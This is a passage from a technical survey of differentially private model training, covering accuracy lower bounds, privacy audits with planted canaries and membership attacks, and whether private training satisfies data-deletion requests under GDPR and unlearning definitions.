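up to a constant factor and never by more than about LR. Noisy gradient descent comes close to this limit, so for such problems DP-SGD is nearly the best method available.

The proof uses a dataset in which each record is a list of d entries, all plus or minus 1/√d, and the best weights point in the direction of the average record. An accurate answer must have the right sign in most of the columns where nearly all records agree. The proof builds the records from fingerprinting codes, which were designed to trace pirated copies of digital content. With these codes, any answer that is accurate on enough columns also matches at least one record more closely than would be expected by chance. An attacker could use that match to show that the record was in the data, so a private answer has to be less accurate.

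With 50,000 records, a million parameters and ε = 2, the expression gives 1% of LR. With a billion parameters, it gives 32%. To keep the loss from growing with the model, the number of records must grow in proportion to √d, so 1,000 times as many parameters require about 32 times as many records.

Neural networks often do better than this lower bound suggests. Their losses are not convex, and real data are rarely as hard as the dataset in the proof. The bound also weakens when the gradients vary mainly along a few directions, because the number of those directions replaces d. In the scaling law McKenna and colleagues fitted, doubling a model's size made the same noise about 5% more harmful, while a √d rule would predict 41%. The bound shows that every private method loses accuracy on some dataset, but it does not predict how much a particular network will lose.

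### A minimum noise for one shuffled epoch

Ertan and van Dijk approach the limit from the noise instead of the error. They consider one epoch of M steps over shuffled data, and prove that either σ is at least

1/√(2 ln M)

or a membership test can clearly succeed. If σ is smaller, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of the best test add up to at most about ½ + ½/√(4π ln M). For blind guessing they add up to 1.

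Their attacker knows much more than a typical user. At every step, it sees the noisy update, the batch size and the exact sum of all the other clipped gradients in the batch. Subtracting that sum gives one number per step, as with random allocation. All M numbers are standard normal if the target is absent, and one of them is shifted by 1/σ if the target is present.

The simplest test is to look for an unusually large number. The largest of M standard normal values is typically a little below √(2 ln M), so a shift of that size stands out. CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 has M = 390 steps per epoch, and √(2 ln 390) is 3.45, so the minimum σ is 1/3.45, or 0.29. At that σ, an attacker who flags the record whenever any number exceeds 3.45 raises a false alarm about 10% of the time. The target's own number exceeds 3.45 half the time, and noise in the other steps raises the share of members caught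 to about 55%.

The minimum falls very slowly as the dataset grows. With batches of 256, it is 0.24 for the 1.3 million images of ImageNet and 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion. Poisson sampling has the same minimum, although the leakage that the proof guarantees below it is about a third smaller on the paper's measure.

In practice, the minimum σ rarely determines how much noise to use, because a run at the minimum has almost no privacy. In the CIFAR-10 example, such a run has a true ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 219 after 25, at δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Keeping ε below 10 requires more noise than the minimum. VaultGemma had roughly 24,500 steps per epoch, for which the minimum σ is about 0.22, and Google used 0.61. The fine-tuning runs by Noor and colleagues had a minimum of about 0.26 and needed a σ of at least 0.4.

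Ertan and van Dijk also trained models at exactly the minimum noise to show how much it reduces accuracy. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, after 25 shuffled epochs.

| Batch size | Minimum σ | Without noise or clipping | At the minimum σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

They conclude that the noise limits accuracy however long the model trains. The experiments support this only for the settings they used. They tuned the learning rate and other optimiser settings without noise, which puts the private runs at a disadvantage, and they trained for at most 25 epochs. The accuracy lost to noise also fell from 39 points to six as the batch grew, although with the largest batch even the non-private model took too few steps to learn well.

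De's classifier reached 81.4% accuracy on the same images at ε = 8. Its σ was 9.4, more than 30 times the minimum for batches of 128, but its batches were 128 times as large, so the noise in each average gradient was a quarter as strong. It also trained for about 655 epochs. The low accuracy in the table therefore comes largely from small batches and short training. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the worst-case attacker rather than to DP-SGD, and suggest studying privacy definitions that assume a weaker attacker.

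## Testing the guarantee with planted records

The accountant's ε is an upper limit on leakage only if the code does what the accountant assumes. An audit estimates a lower limit. The auditor plants a record (a canary) in the training data, attacks the resulting model to find out whether the canary was there, and calculates the smallest ε that would allow the attack's success rate. Tests of this kind confirmed the divisor error described earlier.

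### From guesses to a lower bound

A basic audit works as follows:

1. Choose a canary that should be easy to detect, such as a blank image or a photograph with a wrong label.
2. Train R models without the canary and R models with it, using fresh random draws each time.
3. Give each model a score that should be higher if the canary was in its data. A common choice is the loss on the canary with its sign reversed.
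4. Guess "present" whenever the score exceeds a threshold, and count the detections and false alarms.

An (ε, δ) guarantee limits the detection rate to e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false-alarm rate).

If the attack detects the planted record in 60% of the runs that contain it and raises a false alarm in 5% of the runs that don't, ε is at least ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped, which gives a lower bound of ln(0.95/0.40), or about 0.9. The auditor uses the first bound because it is higher.

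These rates are only estimates. With 200 runs of each kind, the counts would be 120 detections and 10 false alarms. Allowing for chance at 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9.0% and the true detection rate as low as 52.9%. The audit then certifies only ln(0.529/0.090), or about 1.8.

Even with a perfect attack, an auditor can't certify a large ε from a few runs. Suppose the attack detects every canary and raises no false alarms in R runs without one. If its actual false-alarm rate were 3/R, it would still raise none about 5% of the time, since (1 − 3/R)^R is close to e⁻³. The auditor can't rule that rate out, so the certified ε can't be much more than ln(R/3), which is 4.2 for 200 runs and 5.8 for 1,000. Certifying ε = 8 takes about 9,000 runs without the canary and as many with it.

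Auditors can get past this ceiling by assuming that the trade-off curve is Gaussian, as Milad Nasr and colleagues did in 2023. One point on the curve then determines μ. In the example, the pessimistic rates give μ ≈ 1.41, or ε ≈ 6.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ instead of 1.8. The assumption suits many DP-SGD runs, but *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* gives two simple cases in which it fails, one with random sampling and one in which the attacker sees only the last result. In such cases the higher figure is an estimate that the auditor cannot certify.

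Many published audits also overstate their results because the auditor chose the threshold after seeing the scores. Each threshold gives its own lower bound, and the largest is partly due to luck. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated 10,000 audits of a Gaussian release for each of several known values of μ. When they picked the threshold with the largest bound, at a nominal 95% confidence, the bound exceeded the true μ in up to 19% of the audits. An auditor can avoid this by fixing the threshold in advance or by choosing it on one set of models and measuring on another. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest, as a default, splitting the scores into five parts, choosing a threshold on each part and measuring on the other four. Each of the five bounds must then hold at 99% confidence.

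If a valid lower bound exceeds the claimed ε, then the code, the accounting or the stated guarantee is wrong, apart from the small chance of error that the confidence level allows. A lower bound far below the claimed ε does not show that the guarantee holds or that the true ε is that low, because a better canary or score might have given a higher bound.

### What the auditor may plant and see

The provable ε covers an attacker who sees every noisy update and can choose the gradients. Auditors with less power usually measure less leakage. Some auditors insert a gradient directly, for example a vector of length C that points along a single weight. Others can plant only an input, such as an image, and the model determines its gradient. Auditors also differ in how much of the run they see, from every noisy update to only the final model.

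Dorseuil and colleagues repeated several well-known audits and recalculated their bounds with valid thresholds. Matthew Jagielski and colleagues (2020) planted images and looked only at the final model. Meenatchi Annamalai and Emiliano De Cristofaro (2024) did the same, but also chose starting weights that made the planted images as easy as possible to detect. Nasr's team inserted gradients and observed every training step. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere (2024) inserted a crafted gradient at every step but used only the initial and final weights.

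| Audit | Auditor plants | Auditor sees | Claimed ε | Original method | Best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski, 2020 | images | final model | 8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024 | images, with chosen starting weights | final model | 10 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Cebere, 2024 | gradients | final model | 8 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Nasr, 2023 | gradients | every step | 8 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

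Jagielski's original threshold was already valid, and the five-part method improved its bound. For the other three audits, the correction lowered the bound, most sharply at small ε. At a claimed ε of 1, the bound for Nasr's audit fell from 0.54 to 0.04. Part of each drop occurs because the valid methods are more conservative than necessary. They overstated μ in fewer than 0.5% of the simulated audits, when 5% would have been acceptable.

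The table does not show that publishing only the final model makes DP-SGD much more private than the ε its accountant computes. Cebere found that hiding the intermediate models gives no extra protection when the attacker inserts a crafted gradient at every step. When the attacker inserted it at only some steps, the audit reached the theoretical value only with a loss function chosen by the attacker and a large enough batch. *It's Our Loss* (2024) also constructs a loss function for which the final model alone leaks as much as the accountant's bound permits. Any proof of a smaller ε for the final model must therefore make assumptions about the loss.

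A trainer who computes all the gradients and keeps the checkpoints secret can still limit outside attackers to planting inputs and seeing the final model. Audits with that level of access and ordinary starting weights have found much less leakage than the accountant's upper bound.

### Audits from one training run

Training hundreds of copies of a large model to audit it takes too much compute. In 2023 Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed how to audit with a single training run. The auditor creates many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether it enters the training data. After training, the auditor guesses "present" for the canaries with the highest scores and "absent" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

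The guesses are not independent because they all come from one model. But the coin flips are independent, and with δ = 0 the even-odds limit e^ε/(1 + e^ε) applies to each guess even after the other coins are known. The chance of getting at least a given number of guesses right is therefore no greater than the chance of getting that many heads from the same number of flips of a coin with that bias. If 95 of 100 guesses are correct, the bias must be at least 0.898 for a coin to give 95 or more heads at least 5% of the time, so ε is at least ln(0.898/0.102), or about 2.2, with 95% confidence. Even if all r guesses are correct, the lower bound on ε is only about ln(r/3), or 7.4 for 5,000 canaries.

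This method gives loose bounds for Gaussian noise. Dorseuil and colleagues used 5,000 canary gradients to audit an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Steinke's original procedure gave a lower bound on ε of 3.6, which fell to about 3.1 after they corrected for the choice of how many guesses to make. Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues (2025) raised the corrected bound to 4.4 by replacing the single (ε, δ) pair with the full trade-off curve.

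*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the remaining gap to the selection of guesses. An auditor who keeps only the most confident guesses is selecting the most extreme scores, which should be compared with the most extreme scores that a private algorithm would produce. With that correction, the paper's bounds closely matched the theoretical value for Gaussian noise, with and without random sampling.

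*Let's Ask Gauss* uses the scores directly instead of turning them into guesses. At each step, the auditor measures the noisy gradient along the canary's gradient, then adds up the results over the run. The total divided by √T follows a bell curve centred on zero if the canary was absent and on q√T·C if it was present. In the main experiment, with q = 0.082, T = 2,500 and σ = 2.62, the centres are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The auditor estimates both curves from 5,000 canaries and reports the smallest ε consistent with them at 95% confidence.

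The paper tested this method and the two older ones on correct code with a claimed ε of 8, then on three deliberate errors.

| Training code | True ε | Steinke | Mahloujifar | *Let's Ask Gauss* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for C/2, gradients clipped at C | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as accounted for | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate accounted for | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

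An audit exposes an error only if its lower bound exceeds the claimed ε of 8, so the new method caught all three errors and Steinke's caught none. Steinke's audit gave a bound of 5.5 for code with a true ε of 22, which would have looked consistent with the claim. The new method's advantage depends on the scores being Gaussian. They were very nearly Gaussian in these runs, but each canary was a gradient that affected only one weight, and the auditor saw every training step.

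One-run audits are much weaker when the auditor can only plant inputs and inspect the final model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* describes an audit that used 500 wrongly labelled photographs and measured an ε of 0.2 for a model with a claimed ε of 10.

An auditor can also save computation by stopping early. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) treats the audit as a series of bets against the claimed guarantee. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets on each new pair of outputs, one from each dataset. If the claim is true, the bets are not favourable on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore reject the claim and stop as soon as the money reaches 20 units. This method cut the number of samples needed to detect some errors from 50,000 to a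 few hundred, and it exposed faulty DP-SGD code in less than one training run. The test measures a distance between the two output distributions, which the claimed ε limits. At ε = 8 that limit is within 0.1% of the largest possible distance, so the method is useful mainly when the claimed ε is small.

### The gap between provable and measured epsilon

When audits with realistic access find an ε near 1 for a model with a provable ε of 8, the true value could be anywhere between the two. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Saloni Modi and colleagues propose that trainers keep the provable ε and also try to lower the ε that audits can find.

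The method filters out suspicious records by permanently dropping, after each pass over the data, the five records in each class whose gradients have the largest single entry. Over 100 passes, it removes 8% to 10% of the images in two standard datasets. A planted canary tends to have an unusually large gradient, so the method usually removes it early.

The filter does not weaken the provable privacy guarantee, because neighbouring datasets still differ in at most one record after filtering. Suppose the records in one dataset score 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the other dataset also has a canary that scores 8. Dropping the top two leaves 5 and 3 in the first and 7, 5 and 3 in the second, so they still differ in one record. This works only if each record's score depends only on that record and the already private model. If the score compared a record with the average of the others, adding the canary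 would change everyone's score and break the argument. The proof also requires an algorithm that ignores the order of the records, which excludes DP-FTRL. The published pseudocode divides by qn, so under the add-or-remove rule the guarantee also needs a fixed public divisor.

Modi and colleagues tested the filter at a provable ε of 10, using 200 models trained with the canary and 200 trained without it. On MNIST, the measured ε for three kinds of planted image was 2.5 to 3.5 without the filter and 0 to 0.7 with it. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.5 to 2.9 without the filter and below 0.1 with it. In a wider set of 25 comparisons, the filter lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 and by 4.6 in the other. They also tried to design an image that would escape the filter and still be detectable, but the filter always removed it before training ended.

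These measurements used both shortcuts, the Gaussian assumption and the best threshold. With separate models for choosing the threshold and no Gaussian assumption, the unfiltered MNIST models with a blank image as the canary gave a bound of at most 0.7 at ε = 10, and most other unfiltered models gave 0. Audits this small could hardly detect leakage in any model, so a bound of 0 after filtering is weak evidence. A larger MNIST audit with 1,000 models is more convincing, with valid bounds between 0.1 and 1.2 without the filter and 0 with it.

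Modi and colleagues conclude that either filtered training leaks less than the theory allows, or current audits miss some of the leakage. In their view, the measured value describes resistance to the attacks tried so far and is not a guarantee, and new attacks can only raise the value.

Their own experiments also support relying on the provable bound alone. In one attack, the attacker planted 500 identical gradients just below the filter's cut-off, and the measured ε was 27 with and without the filter. In another, 500 large gradients cancelled out 600 smaller ones that pointed the opposite way, and the measured ε was 4.4 without the filter. The filter removed the large gradients, which exposed the smaller ones and raised ε to 27. These figures describe whole groups of records, so they do not contradict a guarantee of ε = 10 for one record, but they show that the filter can increase leakage.

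The filter also makes audits less useful for finding errors. In one test, Modi and colleagues trained with the filter but no privacy noise. An attack that uses only predicted labels detected 0.95% of the canaries at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, compared with 28.5% against an earlier defence without a provable guarantee. An audit of filtered training could therefore miss a programming error that removed the noise. A canary would also often get past the filter in a dataset where many ordinary records have gradients as large as its own, so the worst-case ε is probably close to the unfiltered one.

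The filter also removes a larger share of some groups than of others. On a version of MNIST in which 5% of the digits in each class had an unusual colour, it removed 21% to 28% of that minority and less than 1% of the majority. When the minority was 0.5%, the filter removed all of it.

Only the provable ε can support a promise to the people in the data. A measured ε is useful for finding errors and for choosing between methods with the same provable guarantee, as long as the auditor uses valid statistics and designs new attacks for each method.

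### Fine-tuned language models

Audits of privately fine-tuned language models must account for what the model learned in pre-training. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1B, an open model whose pre-training text is public, so they could compare new data that resembled that text with data that did not. The related data were emails, code and books from the same sources as the pre-training text, while the unrelated data were chat summaries and German Wikipedia articles. The table gives the probability that their strongest membership attack ranked a random training record above a random outside record at ε = 8, where guessing gives 0.50.

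| Fine-tuning method | Unrelated data | Related data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning (learned vectors guide a frozen model) | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| All weights | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Last layer only | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Data similar to the pre-training data leaked more with three of the four methods. Books held out from pre-training leaked about as much as books the model had trained on (0.77 and 0.76), so the model did not need to have seen the same records before. An organisation that tests its privacy on unrelated public text may therefore underestimate the leakage from its own emails if the model was pre-trained on similar emails.

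However, the same attack averaged 0.64 on related data at ε = 0.1, more than the guarantee permits. Exchanging a training record with an outside one changes two records, so with randomly chosen members and negligible δ the average can't exceed e^0.2/(1 + e^0.2), or 0.55. Either the two groups of records differed in some other way, or the training was less private than stated. The same flaw may also have raised the figures at ε = 8. A simpler attack, which compares the fine-tuned model's loss with the original model's, averaged 0.51 on unrelated data and 0.55 on related data at ε = 8.

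Noor and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover a secret, which is harder than detecting membership. In the fine-tuning runs described in the previous section, they planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between one and 50 times, then prompted the models with the text that preceded each one. Without privacy, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B reproduced at least half of the values that appeared 10 times. Gemma 3 1B reproduced at least half of those that appeared 50 times, while VaultGemma stayed below half even at 50. Clipping without noise delayed the leak in Llama and Gemma 2 but did not prevent it. At ε = 5, none of the four models reproduced any of the values.

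The guarantee does not explain this result, because its ε for 50 copies of a record together is 250. The strong noise is a more likely reason, because a model that learns as little as Llama did in those runs can reveal little. The test was also small, with 80 values at the highest frequency, so a recovery rate of almost 4% could have gone unnoticed in any one model. Membership scores did not reliably predict which values a model would reproduce, so a low average score does not show that every planted secret is safe.

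## Deciding whether private training already satisfies a deletion request

A developer may discover after training that some records should not have been in the data. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, list the usual reasons: a person exercises a legal right to deletion, or the data turn out to contain copyrighted text or examples that an attacker planted to corrupt the model (poisoned data). Deleting the stored files leaves the weights unchanged. Retraining without the records removes their influence, but retraining a large model for every request would be far too expensive. DP-SGD limits how much a model can learn from any one record, so a developer who trained with it may be able to leave the model as it is.

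### What European authorities expect

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union a right to erasure, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the national authorities that enforce it. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a request needs one of six grounds. For example, the person may have withdrawn consent when the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data, or the organisation may have used the data unlawfully. The organisation can refuse under five exceptions, including freedom of expression, scientific research and legal claims.

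For that report, 32 authorities questioned 764 organisations and rated their overall compliance as average. Some organisations had responded to erasure requests by anonymising the data ineffectively instead of deleting it, and others had trouble deleting data from back-ups.

An organisation that keeps a privately trained model after a deletion request also relies on anonymisation. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, argue that this can be lawful because properly anonymised information is no longer personal data. According to *AI development meets GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) does not treat AI models trained on personal data as automatically anonymous. Authorities decide case by case, partly by how likely it is that someone could extract the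 data.

If a developer trained on data unlawfully, authorities may order it to erase part or all of the dataset or to retrain the model, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. The lawyer Odia Kagan says they may also order it to erase the model, if that would be proportionate. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ordered a company in 2021 to delete the models it had derived from the data of people who had closed their accounts, according to *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021).

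A small ε is good evidence that extraction is unlikely, but it doesn't settle whether private training legally satisfies the deletion request. The privacy guarantee also covers only the weights, so the organisation still has to delete the stored record and leave it out of future training.

### A definition of unlearning

Ideally, the model after a deletion would be the one that training without the deleted records would have produced. Training is random, so the definition compares probabilities. Let F be the forget set, meaning the records to remove from the dataset S, and let S∖F be the retain set. A is the training algorithm and U is the unlearning procedure, which receives the forget set and the trained model. Sekhari and colleagues call the pair (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every S, every F up to a fixed size and every set E of possible models,

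P[U(F, A(S)) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[U(∅, A(S∖F)) ∈ E] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Methods that come with such a proof are known as certified unlearning.

The comparison model on the right comes from training on the retain set and then running the unlearning procedure with an empty request (∅). An earlier definition, from 2019, compared the unlearned model with the direct output of training. Under that definition, methods that hide their errors with noise had to add noise during training too, which reduced accuracy even if nobody ever asked for a deletion. With the newer definition, these methods can wait to add noise until a request arrives. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) allows any comparison algorithm that never sees the forget set. Retraining from scratch meets the definition with ε = δ = 0.

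The inequality looks like the one for differential privacy, but it only protects the forget set, while differential privacy has to protect every record at once. The same retained records appear on both sides of the inequality, so Koloskova and colleagues describe the retain set as public and only the forget set as private.

Sekhari and colleagues illustrate exact deletion with an average. Suppose the model is 5, the average of the records 2, 4 and 9. To remove the 9, the software multiplies 5 by 3, subtracts 9 and divides by 2. The result is 3, exactly what training on 2 and 4 would give, so the procedure is (0, 0)-unlearning without any noise. But anyone who knows one of the remaining records can work out the other from the average. If the owner of the 4 also asks for deletion, the model becomes 2, the last person's record.

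### Why one record needs no further step

If the unlearning procedure U always returns the trained model unchanged, the definition of unlearning compares A(S) with A(S∖F). When F contains one record, S and S∖F are neighbouring datasets under the add-or-remove rule, and the inequality is the definition of differential privacy. A model trained with (ε, δ)-differential privacy therefore already satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning for any single record.

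VaultGemma's guarantee uses the zero-out rule instead. With independently drawn batches, this makes practically no difference. The blank record adds nothing to the gradient sum, so training with it matches training with the record removed, as long as q, T and the divisor stay the same. Under the replacement rule, the comparison model was trained on some other record in place of the deleted one, so the trainer should check that the accounting also covers plain removal.

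The argument fails if the record influenced the model in some other way, for example through a tokenizer, a choice of settings or a later fine-tuning run without noise. Keeping the model also leaves ε unchanged. At ε = 2, the record may have made some outputs up to 7.4 times as likely, whereas retraining would remove its influence completely.

For simple models, the true ε for unlearning may be smaller than the ε from private training, because the latter covers a worst case that may require retained records quite unlike the real ones. Heinzler and colleagues show how to claim a smaller ε for unlearning when the actual retain set keeps the model stable.

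### The cost for several records

One person's data often fills several records, so a deletion request can cover a group. The guarantee for a group follows from removing one record at a time. If P₀ is the probability of an outcome with all the records, P₁ with one fewer and P₂ with two fewer, then

P₀ ≤ e^ε·P₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε)·P₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ.

For k records, this gives the earlier conversion, in which ε becomes kε and δ becomes δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). A common shortcut replaces the new δ with the larger k·e^(kε)·δ.

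If a document fills five VaultGemma sequences, each with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, its ε is 10 and its δ is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ by the shortcut or 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ by the exact sum. For ten sequences, ε is 20 and δ is 0.5 by the shortcut or 0.008 by the exact sum. The guarantee for ten sequences is meaningless in practice, since it would allow outputs to be 485 million times as likely with the document as without it.

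Much of this growth comes from reducing the guarantee to a single (ε, δ) pair. Under the rule from Dong and colleagues, μ grows only to kμ for k records. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) uses an equivalent rule for ρ, another measure of privacy loss, which grows to k²ρ. For Gaussian noise, ρ is μ²/2. The table compares calculating from the pair with calculating from μ for a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 0.5, which has ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The last two columns give the largest share of members that a test could catch at a 1% false-alarm rate.

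| Records | ε and δ for the group | μ for the group | Limit from ε and δ | Limit from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 4, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 | 55% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 6, 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 | 99.8% | 20% |
| 5 | 10, 0.03 | 2.5 | over 99.9% | 57% |
| 10 | none (δ above 1) | 5.0 | 100% | 99.6% |

Someone who knows only the (ε, δ) pair would conclude that deleting three records already requires training a new model. If they also knew μ, they would see that the existing model still gives some protection for three records, but very little for ten.

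No single μ describes VaultGemma well, because its ε comes from a few very rare steps. But the same kind of calculation that explained its ε also works with all of a document's sequences treated as one group. In the worst case, where all their gradients point the same way, ε at the original δ is roughly 5 for five sequences and 7 for ten. Multiplying the published ε by the group size would give 10 and 20, so an owner who receives a deletion request should rerun the accountant for the group instead.

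The answer also depends on whose records count towards k. If 1,000 people with one record each ask for deletion, the unlearning definition compares the model with one trained without all 1,000 records, and the group guarantee is useless. Each person still has the original guarantee, which compares the model with one trained on everything except their record. For a right that belongs to individuals, these separate guarantees are a reasonable basis for keeping the model, although they don't hide what many of the 1,000 records have in common. For poisoned data, the relevant comparison is with a model trained without any of the poisoned records, because those records do their damage together.

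### How many records each approach can delete

A method's deletion capacity is the number of records it can delete before the model becomes too inaccurate. Sekhari and colleagues defined a model as too inaccurate if its loss on new data exceeds the best possible by more than 0.01, and they required the model to stay within that limit even if an adversary chooses which records to delete. They proved that, for convex problems, unlearning can have a much larger deletion capacity than private training.

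Hiding m records without any later update to the model requires noise proportional to m/n in each weight. The length of the noise vector also grows with √d, so the harm is roughly (m/n)√d, and keeping it constant limits m to about n/√d. An unlearning procedure can first use the forget set to correct the weights for the missing records. Sekhari and colleagues' correction leaves an error of order (m/n)². Noise added after the request has to hide only that error, so the limit rises to about n/d^(1/4).

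The table gives both limits for a million records, leaving out constants and the dependence on ε and δ.

| Parameters d | Private training alone, n/√d | Update after the request, n/d^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 10⁸ | 100 | 10,000 |

Huang and Canonne closed the remaining gap for private training. For convex losses and an allowed excess loss of α, the capacity is of order

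nεα/√(d ln(1/δ)).

They proved that no method that stores only the model can do better on every such problem. The extra capacity of unlearning therefore depends on storing something else. Sekhari and colleagues' method keeps a d × d matrix of second derivatives, which would take about 4 TB for a model with a million parameters. Other methods keep the training data, and Huang and Canonne point out that this leaves the data open to theft.

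Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) removed the dependence on d, the number of model parameters, in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*. Their procedure continues training on the retain set until the weights are very close to the best ones for those records, then adds a little noise. For strongly convex losses, which have a single, clearly curved minimum, it can delete about n√α records.

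No method can improve on that rate, because deletions can make the retained data misleading. Suppose a model estimates the average of 1,000 fair coin flips, 500 of which are ones. If 100 people whose records are ones delete them, even perfect retraining gives 400/900, or about 0.44, instead of 0.5. After 167 such deletions, the estimate is about 0.4 and its squared error is about 0.01.

Updating the trained weights can also take longer than starting again. Allouah and colleagues prove that this can happen when a single record very different from the rest pulls the weights far away. They limit this pull by discarding the most extreme gradient values at each training step, much as private training limits it by clipping.

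These results show that unlearning is the better tool when many records must be deleted from a convex model, such as logistic regression. They do not establish deletion capacities for neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

The definition of unlearning covers only the updated model, not what someone can learn by comparing it with the old one. In the example with three records, the published average was 5 before the deletion and 3 after it. Anyone who saw both can calculate the deleted record as 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9. The update met the definition perfectly, with ε = δ = 0, but the person who asked to be forgotten is now more exposed than before the request. Heinzler and colleagues cite several published attacks that compare models in this way, some of which also recover information about retained records.

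Keeping a private model avoids this risk because there is no new model to compare it with. Private retraining is also safe for the deleted record if the original model was private. The new run does not use that record, and the original guarantee already holds against an attacker who knows all the others, so the deleted record's μ stays the same. The retained records lose some privacy because they contribute to both models. If each run has μ = 0.5, their total μ after one retraining is 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71, which raises ε from 2 to about 2.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵. After nine retrainings, ε is about 7.5.

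If the original model was trained without privacy, no later step can protect a deleted record from someone who kept a copy of that model.

### Repeated requests

Deletion requests usually arrive one after another. For unlearning procedures that leave the model unchanged when the request is empty and store nothing except the model, Huang and Canonne prove that the guarantees for successive requests combine in the same way as those for a group of records. Twelve monthly updates, each with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, give a total of ε = 6 and δ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁴. An owner who plans to update a model for years therefore needs to choose the noise for the whole series of updates.

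Some models keep learning from new data between deletion requests. For these, *Online Learning and Unlearning* (Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal, 2025) requires every output after a deletion to be close to what the learner would have produced without any of the records deleted so far. A learner with a Rényi privacy guarantee of order α already meets this requirement for k deletions, but the guarantee holds only at the lower order α/k, and its ε grows by a factor of k^1.6, or about 28 for eight deletions.

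These calculations assume that the requests do not depend on what the model has revealed. Koloskova and colleagues state that their definition covers records removed one by one only under that condition. To see why it is needed, suppose training picks one of four records, A, B, C and D, at random and publishes it. Unlearning picks again from the retained records if the published one is in the forget set, and otherwise does nothing. For any request fixed in advance, this matches retraining exactly. But if someone sees that B was published and then asks for C and D to be deleted, the published record stays B, whereas retraining on A and B would publish A half the time.

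Deletion requests often depend on the model, since people are most likely to ask for deletion after a model has repeated something about them. An algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability 10⁻⁵ is almost certainly harmless to a person chosen in advance, but among a million people it exposes about ten, and they are the most likely to complain. Telling them that the model already satisfies the definition of unlearning would be formally correct but wouldn't help them. If a model reproduces someone's data, its owner should treat that as a leak to fix, whatever the stated ε.

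### When to keep, retrain or unlearn

Keeping the model is the best answer when it was trained privately, the privacy unit covers what the person wants deleted, and the recalculated guarantee for their records is still strong. This is easy to check after user-level training. With smaller units, the owner has to count the records the person contributed, including duplicates. The owner should set a limit before any requests arrive, for example a maximum μ of 1 for all of a person's records together, and change the model when a request exceeds it.

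Retraining is the better choice if the forget set is large, if the records were poisoned, or if an authority has ordered it. An unlicensed collection may contain thousands of documents, far more than a group guarantee can cover. Small models often need so little compute that the owner can retrain them for every request. For larger models, the owner can collect requests and leave the records out of the next scheduled run. The EDPB has not settled every question of timing, and its report suggests further guidance on what erasure "without undue delay" means for back-ups.

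Unlearning is worth considering when the model was trained without enough privacy, retraining would cost too much, and the owner still has the retained data. It works best when the forget set is small. The owner should also withdraw the old model so that it is harder to compare with the new one.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues propose combining private training with fine-tuning. The owner trains a base model on a protected version of the data, for example one with differential privacy, then fine-tunes a copy on the original records for use in production. When a deletion request arrives, the owner fine-tunes a new copy of the base model on only the retained records. The deleted record then has the protection of the base model. The method works for any type of model and takes one fine-tuning run. The production model before the deletion lacked this protection, so comparing it with its replacement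 could still expose the record.

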